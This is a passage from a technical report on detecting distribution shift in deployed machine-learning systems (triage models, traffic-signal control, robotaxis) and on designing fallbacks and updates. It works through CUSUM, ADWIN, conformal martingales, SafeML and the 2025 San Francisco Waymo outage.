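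When a hospital tests several inputs for change, a common precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 inputs, a 1% rate becomes 0.05% per test, and the weekly critical value rises from 0.046 to 0.058. Separate tests can still miss a change in how inputs combine, such as low blood pressure becoming more common among younger patients and rarer among older ones.

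### How long it takes to notice more missed patients

Suppose a triage model's miss rate rises from 5% to 8% in a hospital with 20 high-acuity patients a day. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of patients it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, n is 383, which takes 19 days to reach. If labels arrive seven days late, the hospital learns of the problem after 26 days. By then the model has missed about 42 high-acuity patients, 16 more than it would have missed at p₀. Cutting the label delay to one day would reduce the extra misses to 12.

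Larger failures show up sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay for its method that varies inversely with the harm. In the triage example, detecting a rise to 11% takes 107 patients, or a little over five days. But the model then misses 1.2 extra patients a day, so the total number of extra misses, including those during the label delay, is still about 15. More than half of these happen while the hospital waits for labels, so for severe failures, faster labels help more than a better test. A hospital could use early signs, such as a nurse moving a waiting patient up to level 2, although these would not reveal every miss.

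For a group with only one high-acuity patient a day, detecting the rise to 8% would take more than a year.

### CUSUM and ADWIN

The calculation above assumes that the hospital starts counting when the change begins. If it tests in blocks of 383 patients and the change comes halfway through a block, the first block with only the new miss rate ends almost 29 days later. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids fixed blocks by updating a score S after every labelled patient:

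S = max(0, previous S + w)

The value of w is ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05), or +0.47, for a missed patient and ln(0.92 ÷ 0.95), or −0.032, for a correctly rated one, so about 15 correct ratings cancel one miss. At a 5% miss rate there are 19 correct ratings for every miss, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 8% there are only 11 or 12, so the score climbs.

The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it would detect the rise to 8% after about 14 days on average and have a false alarm roughly every five months. With a threshold of 4, detection would take 20 days and false alarms would come about every 15 months. The label delay adds to both detection times. These figures assume independent patients and a known rate of 5% at release. If the true rate at release was 6%, S would climb more often even without any change.

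CUSUM also requires the hospital to choose in advance what size of rise to look for. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which adjusts to the data instead. Users can feed it a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one (scikit-multiflow, *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*). ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares older parts of it with newer ones. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

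Detectors of this kind rarely overlook a drift but tend to raise many false alarms, according to Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023). ADWIN also drops the results from before the change, after which a miss rate of 8% becomes its new baseline. The hospital therefore still has to compare the current rate with the original limit of 5%.

### Twenty-four false alarms a day

A city that tests 300 intersections eight times a day runs 2,400 tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it gets 24 false alarms daily even if traffic never changes. Staff who investigate 24 of these every day will probably stop taking them seriously. The city has several remedies:

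| Remedy | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate per test to 1 in 72,000 | One a month | Each test needs about 2.5 times as much traffic, or 7.5 hours instead of three |
| Require two alarms in a row | One every four days, if errors are independent | At least three more hours; an 80% chance of detection becomes 64% for the first pair |
| Test the whole city together | One every 12 or 13 days | A change at one junction disappears in the average |
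| Use a test that stays valid under continuous checking, with a 1% limit per junction | At most three expected in total, however long it runs | Detection can be much slower, especially if the change comes late |

None of these remedies helps if the test compares the wrong periods. Monday's rush hour differs from Sunday's, so comparing them raises a correct but useless alarm. The city should compare each hour with the same hour on similar days.

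Even at a single junction, the chance of an error grows if the operator keeps checking. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. When they checked it once, it was wrong about as often as intended, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the chance of at least one error soon rose well above 10%. An operator could divide the permitted error probability among an endless series of tests, giving later tests less. Under one such scheme, with a total of 1% and eight tests a day, each test at the end of the first month is allowed an error probability of only about one in ten million.

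### Checking after every patient

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that remains valid however often someone looks at it. The operator picks a measure of error, such as the miss rate, and a tolerated increase ε. The null hypothesis is that the error in use, R_T, is no higher than the error at release, R_S, plus the tolerance:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

1. From labelled data at release, calculate an upper confidence bound U on R_S.
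2. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence bound L on R_T. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so it is lower than an ordinary one.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the two bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm means that the error has probably risen by more than the tolerated amount. This guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it still holds if labels arrive late and the data keep drifting. The operator can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit on the error, such as 5%.

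Their tightest bounds for stable data are based on betting, as a simplified version of the triage example illustrates. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate exceeds 5%. Each missed patient multiplies the stake by 1.6, and each correct rating multiplies it by 0.968. If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the gambler can expect no gain, since 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 is just under 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches c is then at most 1 ÷ c, by Ville's inequality.

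With c = 20, the hospital has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. If the miss rate is 8% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 400 patients, or 20 days. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, and detection takes about 30 days.

A change that comes later takes longer to find. After 100 days at a 5% error rate, the gambler's stake has typically shrunk to about a millionth, and at 8% it takes nearly three months to return to 1. Practical methods bet more cautiously, but they can have a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas's version for drifting data tests the average error since monitoring began. After 100 days at 5% and 20 days at 8%, that average is only 5.5%.

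The operator can fix this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen. On average, they will happen no more often than once every 1 ÷ δ observations, where δ is the error rate of each test. At δ = 5%, that could be once every 20 patients, or daily in a hospital that sees 20 patients a day. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, that hospital has to set δ at 1 in 20,000.

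### Telling covariate shift from concept drift

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, also use bets, but on how unusual each new prediction error is. They compare it with n reference cases and calculate a *conformal p-value*:

p = (number of larger errors + u × number of ties) ÷ (n + 1)

The ties include the new case itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so the stake grows when errors are unusually large. The running stake is called a *conformal test martingale*, and raising an alarm when it reaches c = 100 again limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%.

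A standard test of this kind reacts to any change, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the reference cases to match the new mix of inputs. A second monitor watches only the inputs, and the combination suggests a cause:

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that the reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large for the reweighting |
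| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

One of the paper's examples is a sepsis model. More young adults among the patients would cause the first pattern, patients far older than those in the training data would cause the second, and a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would cause the third. The cause of an alarm is less certain when two changes coincide. If older patients arrive at the same time as the new microbe, both monitors raise alarms and the hospital could attribute them to age alone.

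The paper's general guarantee assumes that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The first four versions omitted this assumption. A triage queue could violate this assumption if several critical patients in a row leave nurses less time for the next one. The correction doesn't affect the reported experiments.

### Comparing detection speeds

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of methods for detecting changes in data from unlabelled samples. It tested them on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects that had been altered, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of one class. The best method overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the classifier's output probabilities instead of the raw pixels. It detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and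 79% with 10,000.

Detection rates varied widely with the size of the shift, which the average does not show. With 100 images, the same method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small ones.

Some detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the training images showed objects from one half of a full turn and the new images showed them from the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also reports harmless shifts in medical data, from an experiment on the readmission of diabetes patients.

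Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the images that differ most from the reference data and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every image. A robotaxi operator could use the same idea to choose which pedestrian encounters to check by hand. However, accuracy on the most unusual cases will often be lower than overall accuracy, so estimating the miss rate still requires a random sample.

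Luo and colleagues developed an input monitor for robots and tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft and on a real robot that floats like a spacecraft. A neural network receives one original and one new recording and guesses which is newer. If the data haven't shifted, it can be right only half the time. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 guesses. The method detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than a baseline and always before the robot failed.

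That record comes from changes the network could easily recognise. With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if more than 62% of the guesses are right, so a shift that allows only 58% correct guesses could go undetected for a very long time. Luo and colleagues also limit the method to gradual change over repeated runs, so it would not protect a car against a sudden change such as a splash of mud.

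Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly error monitors detected concept drift on three datasets, including a US survey of medical spending. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, their method needed 116 labelled cases to detect the drift in the medical data, while the test from Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537. When both methods were allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, they needed 102 and 111 cases respectively. On bicycle rentals, the Podkopaev and Ramdas test was marginally faster.

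The large difference under the stricter guarantee arises partly because the two methods test for different changes. A conformal martingale can react to any change in the pattern of errors, including an improvement, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas test only whether the error has risen. In their experiments on distorted digits, only shifted images consistently set off the alarm, although other distortions looked worse to the human eye. All these comparisons are measured in cases rather than days, and a label delay of a week would slow both methods equally.

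### Estimating reliability from statistical distance

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposed a family of monitors that use statistical distance to estimate accuracy without new labels. The developer stores the distribution of each input variable for each class in the training data. In use, the monitor collects a batch of inputs, sorts them by the class the model predicts, and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system accepts the model's predictions. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more data, and if it is far too large, a person takes over. A German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, cites SafeML, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025).

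The original method did not specify how many inputs to collect or where to set the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) addressed both questions with a simulated car driven in a safe, moderate or dangerous style. A power calculation gave 91 inputs, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of data. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time, so the monitor can detect lasting fog but can't respond in time to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

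To set the threshold, they measured how far misclassified inputs were from the training data. On average, these were much farther away than correctly classified inputs. For one model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. But the test of the threshold was easy. A batch of 120 inputs counted as wrong only if the model had misclassified all of them, and as right if it had classified at least 80% correctly. A batch with half its inputs wrong counted as neither, although a manufacturer would want to know about it.

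The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave no suitable threshold for the moderate driving style, and all the measures did much worse for the dangerous one. In a separate test on German traffic signs, the distance completely separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers came from a type of sign that the researchers had left out of training, and a distance measure should find such errors most easily. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

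Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, extended SafeML to forecasts. Their reliability score, StaDRe, combines past error with distance:

StaDRe = (2 − E − d ÷ d₀) ÷ 2

E is the mean squared error on similar stretches of past data, d is the distance between the new data and those stretches, and d₀ is the distance between those stretches and a series of zeros. The score is 1 if both E and d are zero. Using a series of zeros as the reference is questionable because d₀ is small when the similar past data are near zero, so even a minor shift then brings a large penalty. The companion measure, StaDRo, fits a curve to past errors and distances. It rates the model as robust while d is below the distance at which the curve reaches the largest acceptable error.

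Akram and colleagues tested both measures only on share prices. For Google shares, error and distance mostly rose together. For JP Morgan, one period had a distance of 78.9 and an error of 3.3, while the next had a smaller distance, 66.7, but a larger error, 7.2. Any distance limit strict enough to reject the second period would also have rejected the first. In a study of traffic forecasts by Bishi and colleagues, three distance measures failed to identify the harmful shifts. This is another reason to check such a curve against local errors before relying on it.

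A curve fitted to past shifts is also of little use for predicting the effects of new kinds of shift. Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) notes that one method, robust conformal prediction, assumes the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions will stay below a set bound, and needs more calibration data as that bound grows.

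### When the reference moves too

Many monitors compare new data with recent data, which avoids alarms about changes the operator has already accepted. But slow drift becomes part of the reference data, as with the gradual loss of sensitivity described earlier. In a hospital with 6,000 patients a month, for example, the share aged over 75 might rise by half a percentage point every month. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing each month with the previous one would rarely detect this drift, because at a 1% false-alarm rate it requires a gap of about three points.

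If the reference stays fixed at the month of release, the gap reaches three points after six months. If the hospital keeps adding new months to the reference, detection takes about eight months. But a fixed reference causes an alarm every winter. To avoid this, the hospital can keep a separate reference for each season, taken from the years before release, and replace each one only after someone has checked that the model still works on the new patients.

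### Why input tests cannot detect pure concept drift

Pure concept drift leaves the input distribution P(X) unchanged, so every statistic calculated from the inputs and every output of an unchanged model has the same distribution as before. A test on these inputs or outputs with a 1% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm 1% of the time, even with more data or a better distance measure.

When a hospital starts treating a condition at home, the patients at the triage desk look the same, so monitoring their ages, complaints and vital signs does not detect the change. Vehicle counts may also look the same after a road closure, but the city can measure the longer queue within the hour.

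*Available Guardrails* (2026) makes the same point about corrections, noting that reweighting the old data by how common each input has become does nothing when P(X) has not changed. In the paper's experiments, monitoring detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. If each probe were a high-acuity patient with a known outcome, the hospital in the triage example would need 100 days to reach 2,000.

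## What takes over when the model cannot be relied on

An alarm is useful only if something else can do the model's job or stop it safely. The usual design pairs the learned component with a much simpler part that engineers can check thoroughly. The simple part may only limit the model, as when a junction controller blocks conflicting green lights, or it may replace the model, as when signals return to fixed timings. A replacement usually does the job less well than the model, but designers accept this because it runs only when needed.

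The system must also detect the problem, switch over and complete the fallback before harm occurs. A car at 50 km/h that takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch over, then brakes at 6 m/s², travels 23 metres before it stops. If the monitor reacts only when a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time.

| Fallback | Trigger | Time available | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
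| Flashing signals | Conflicting greens | Under half a second | Much of the junction's capacity |
| Fixed signal timings | Dead detectors, a lost connection or a monitor's alarm | A minute or two | Adjustment to current traffic |
| Nurse decides alone | Nurse disagrees, or the model gives no rating | A few minutes | Staff time and any benefit from the model |
| Car asks for remote advice | A scene the software cannot resolve | Seconds if it blocks traffic | Traffic flow behind the car |
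| Car stops | A fault, or conditions outside its design domain | Seconds | The trip, and sometimes a lane |

### Flashing lights and fixed timings

In a US signal cabinet, a malfunction management unit measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, separately from the controller and any learned model. Technicians program it with the pairs of movements that may have green together. If any other pair gets green at once, the unit disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash, usually until a technician resets it. The NEMA TS 2 standard requires it to react to any conflict longer than 0.45 seconds and ignore those shorter than 0.2 seconds, so that a brief electrical disturbance doesn't shut down the intersection. A unit with 16 channels has only 120 pairs of channels, so testers can try them all.

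Drivers treat flashing red lights as stop signs, which keeps the junction usable but slow. Suppose a junction can serve 2,400 vehicles an hour with signals and 1,400 as a four-way stop. If 2,000 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue at the four-way stop grows by 600 vehicles an hour.

The unit does not react to bad timing, such as a side street that stays red for ten minutes. Limits on the length of each green can prevent the worst cases, and the controller can return to fixed timings if the model keeps reaching those limits. Before switching, the controller has to complete the yellow and all-red periods, and neighbouring junctions may need a few cycles to coordinate again. How much service the city loses depends on the age of the backup plan. The Cambridge trial described earlier found little difference between learned control and a recently recalibrated conventional system, but a plan based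 on five-year-old counts could perform much worse.

Both fallbacks need electricity. If the power fails and the cabinet has no battery, the signals go dark and drivers have to treat the junction as a four-way stop.

### Nurses and models that abstain

In triage, the nurse can overrule a recommendation at any time, but has to do so before a seriously ill patient returns to the waiting room. A model can also *abstain*, giving no recommendation and leaving the decision to the nurse. Developers can make it abstain when the estimated risk is close to a threshold, or when the patient is unlike those in the training data.

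Abstention reduces misses only if the person who takes over does better than the model on the patients it abstains on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arriving patients are high-acuity, and the model would miss eight of them. It abstains on 150 patients, 30 of them high-acuity, including six of the eight it would have missed. If nurses working alone miss a third of the 30, which is about the rate that Sax and colleagues measured in California, they miss ten. With the two that the model still misses, the total rises from eight to 12. If a senior doctor sees the 150 patients instead and misses only three of the 30, the total falls to five.

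Abstention also does little to prevent confident errors. In pure concept drift, the inputs look the same as before, so a model that uses them to decide when to abstain won't abstain more often, even though more of its answers are wrong.

### Clinicians shown wrong advice

A nurse who can overrule the model may still follow it when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones.

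In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with 73% accuracy when they had no AI advice. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, advice does more harm than good once more than about a fifth of it comes from the biased model. Showing clinicians pictures of which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered only about two points, which could have been chance.

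Neither experiment involved triage nurses or live patients. Nurses can talk to the patient, which may help them notice a bad recommendation, but they also have less time. In the earlier triage example, the model could miss 10% of high-acuity patients and the team would still meet the 5% limit, because nurses caught half of the model's misses. If nurses come to trust the model and catch only a quarter, the team misses 7.5%.

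Defenders of human oversight reply that better displays reduce this effect. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to make their own decision first or ask to see the advice. The participants were not clinicians, and they liked these designs less. Abstention can help too, provided the display hides the model's guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) found that people classifying wildlife photographs that a model had passed on to them did better when they knew the model had deferred but did not see its answer.

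A hospital could apply both ideas by having nurses enter their own rating before the recommendation appears. This takes a few seconds per patient and also records how nurses perform without the model. The hospital should still measure how often nurses correct wrong recommendations, because a display that worked with photographs may not work at a crowded triage desk.

### Where a car can safely stop

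A driverless car can slow down, request remote advice, pull over or stop where it is. Engineers call a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip a *minimal-risk condition*. Waymo's remote staff answer requests from the software, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in ten seconds, so it has to handle immediate danger without remote help and can request advice once it has slowed or stopped.

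A self-driving car that stops on a quiet street with good visibility usually delays other drivers by a few seconds, but stopping in a tunnel can cause a crash. Suppose the car stops beyond a bend in the tunnel, and a driver behind it at 80 km/h sees it from 60 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs about 75 metres to stop and hits the stationary car at roughly 47 km/h. Driving slowly to the exit might be safer if the self-driving car can still follow its lane.

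Stopping can also harm people far away. A car that blocks a fire engine may be in no danger itself, but the delay can be fatal to someone in a burning building. Requirements for the fallback must therefore specify where the car may stop and how soon it must move, as well as how reliably it stops.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. The chronology below combines the company's filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026), the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages as reported in Mass Transit's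 *CA* (2026):

- **12:00 p.m.** The first signal failures appear.
- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic.
- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline.
- **About 5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer.
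- **5:14 p.m.** An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.** Firefighters are on their way to a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles. At 5:46 the mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about it, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service.
- **6 to 8 p.m.** The city receives the largest share of its reports about stalled cars.
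- **8:24 p.m.** The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they were classed as unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that staff had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Its page also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total is not a count of failures at dark signals.

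Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo blames the delays on a backlog of requests and says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The crossings suggest that the cars could usually recognise a dark signal, but they do not show that the service worked well, since a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed safely could also count as a success.

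Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but city records show that one was already in firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. They had run into a similar problem in June 2025, when Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

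SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that the records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Even so, the cases of the ambulance and the blocked fire crews show that stopping was not always the safe choice. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the backlog, although waiting for confirmation in the middle of a junction was still part of the software's design.

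### What changed afterwards

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to deal with first. It declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests it could handle.

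California has also adopted new rules, whose emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A state bill, SB 1246, would also generally require companies to move an obstructing car within five minutes, or within 30 minutes if it needs a tow truck or staff on site (California Legislature).

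A quick answer helps only if the car can then move. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that three days after the emergency rules took effect, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours. The mayor raised the matter with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

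The last resort is to withdraw the service. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways because they had again entered construction zones, despite fixes made after similar incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work. The ban removes the hazard, but passengers lose every freeway trip, even where there is no construction.

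### When every car needs help at once

Remote assistance that works well on ordinary days can still fail in an emergency. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help at once. One operator can help five cars in ten minutes, so helping all 1,000 in that time takes 200 operators. With 20 operators it takes 100 minutes, and the average car waits about 50 minutes.

On an ordinary day, 20 operators may be enough for 1,000 cars. If each car needs help once every two hours, the fleet makes about 500 requests an hour, which keep about 17 operators busy. In a blackout, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The 20 operators can handle only ten requests a minute, so each car gets help about once every 100 minutes and stands still for about 90 of them.

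Reducing the number of requests can therefore work better than hiring staff. If cars in the blackout requested confirmation only once per 100 minutes of driving, 20 operators could just about keep up. But each request removed is also a safety check removed, so the company first needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without confirmation.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. According to a Stanford CIS post, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. If staff treated each car as a separate request, they would waste answers on cars that were still boxed in.

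Hospitals and cities have the same problem on a smaller scale. A triage model that abstains on 15% of 200 daily patients creates 30 extra reviews a day. If an epidemic raises the share to half, the 100 reviews take more than eight hours of staff time at five minutes each, when staff are already busy. If a fault sets the signals at 300 junctions flashing and each of ten crews takes 45 minutes per junction, the last junction returns to normal after more than 22 hours. A requirement for the fallback should therefore state how much simultaneous demand the fallback must handle. For a vehicle fleet, it might have to answer 95% of requests within a minute when half the vehicles ask for help within ten minutes.

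### Several models instead of one

Developers can also try to avoid needing a fallback by running several models and comparing their answers, an approach called *N-version machine learning*. The models can differ in design or training data, or receive different versions of the same input.

Machida (2025) compared six two-version systems on handwritten digits. The systems combined two neural networks with original and noisy images, and answered only when both versions agreed. They gave wrong answers for 0.33% to 0.84% of digits, so the best combination made 60% fewer errors than the worst. These figures do not measure the gain over a single model. They also count a withheld answer as a success, so a system that never answered would score perfectly.

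The benefit shrinks when one shift affects all the models, as with the camera and lidar in the earlier example. Suppose a car brakes when either of two detectors finds a pedestrian. In clear weather, each misses 1% of pedestrians, and the second misses 20% of those the first misses. Together they miss 0.2%, a fifth as many as one detector. In fog, each misses 30%, and the second misses 90% of those the first misses, so together they miss 27%. If 5% of encounters happen in fog, the pair misses about 1.5% of pedestrians overall, while a single detector misses about 2.5%. Nearly nine-tenths of the pair's misses come from fog.

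Machida also tested three object detectors in a driving simulator, using a voting rule to combine their outputs. The researchers imitated faults by changing a detector's parameters at random. The system tolerated one damaged detector, but more than one could make it unsafe. When the software periodically replaced the detectors with healthy copies, the car had no collisions on any of the tested routes. These results are useful evidence about faults that damage detectors one at a time. But fog, a new type of vehicle or a changed road layout can affect all three at once, and reloading them would not help because the healthy copies learned from the same old data.

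## Updating a model that has already been approved

A developer whose triage model starts missing more patients can adjust one threshold, redesign the whole system or do something in between. Larger changes can fix more problems, but they need more data and make more of the old test results obsolete.

| Choice | What it repairs | Data needed | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Nothing, which is right if the change is harmless or brief | Enough labels to show that errors are within the limit | A slow decline continues |
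| Move the threshold | Too many errors of one kind, if the ranking still holds | Recent patients with known outcomes | It trades one kind of error for the other |
| Recalibrate | Risk estimates that are too high or too low overall | The same, with enough serious cases among them | It can spoil estimates that were right for some groups |
| Retrain on recent data | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Many labelled cases, including rare ones | It can forget old cases and learn from distorted labels |
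| Redesign | A missing input, sensor or rule | A new requirement, new data and new tests | It can add faults that no earlier test looked for |

### From a new threshold to a new design

Moving the threshold is the quickest fix. In the earlier example of a new record system, lowering the threshold from 10% to 6% restored the original ratings, but the estimates stayed 40% too low. A hospital that used them to forecast demand for beds would still prepare too few.

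Recalibration corrects the estimates. A common method works with the log-odds of a risk p, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Developers recalibrate a model by fitting an intercept a and a slope b to recent outcomes. Changing a moves all estimates up or down. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, a risk of 20% becomes 13%. Changing b spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a risk of 1% becomes 2.5% and a risk of 90% becomes 85%. Recalibration does not change how patients are ranked as long as b is positive, so it cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking them. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, recommends recalibration when the ranking holds but the estimates are systematically off, and re-estimating the model's weights when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

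Recalibration can do harm if only one group has changed. Suppose a model estimates half the actual risk for patients who speak another language, and the correct risk for everyone else. Raising all estimates until the average is correct would still underestimate the first group's risk and would now overestimate everyone else's.

Retraining an approved model on new data can fix a problem, but may make the model worse at cases it used to handle well. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to find collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, then continued the training with 5,000 images from another. The AUROC rose by 0.075 on average at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the original one. Keeping old images in the training set would probably have reduced this drop. A triage model trained only on data from the last three years has the same weakness, since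 that data excludes an epidemic from four years ago.

Retraining also builds in the distortion described earlier, in which patients saved by a correct alarm look like false alarms in the records.

An updated model can make fewer errors overall and still make new ones. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 high-acuity patients and the new one misses 40. The new version may have found 25 of the 50 and missed 15 others whom the old version would have caught. If 12 of those 15 have diabetes, the update has created a hazard for diabetics, and nurses who had learned where the old version often failed will not expect it.

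Some faults need a redesign, such as the missing rule for stopping at deep water in Waymo's cars.

### Fixed schedules, alarms and continuous learning

The simplest policy is to update on fixed dates. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for updating clinical models continually instead of replacing them once they are out of date. It mentions QRISK, a British heart disease risk model that its developers update every year.

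Frequent updates can make a model worse if each one uses little data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, predicted deaths within a year of a lung transplant and updated the model every quarter for six years. A quarter contained about 456 patients and 60 deaths, from which a full refit estimated 15 parameters. Refitting on the latest quarter alone gave an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.603 for a model they never updated. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.02 for the refitted model and 0.79 for the one never updated. Recalibrating only the intercept gave an AUROC of 0.605 and brought the average predicted risk closer to the actual death rate. When each refit used two years of data, the AUROC was 0.602.

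Even the successful updates would have worked less well in practice, because Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model for each quarter using the one-year outcomes of the previous quarter's patients. A real transplant programme would have had to wait about a year for those outcomes.

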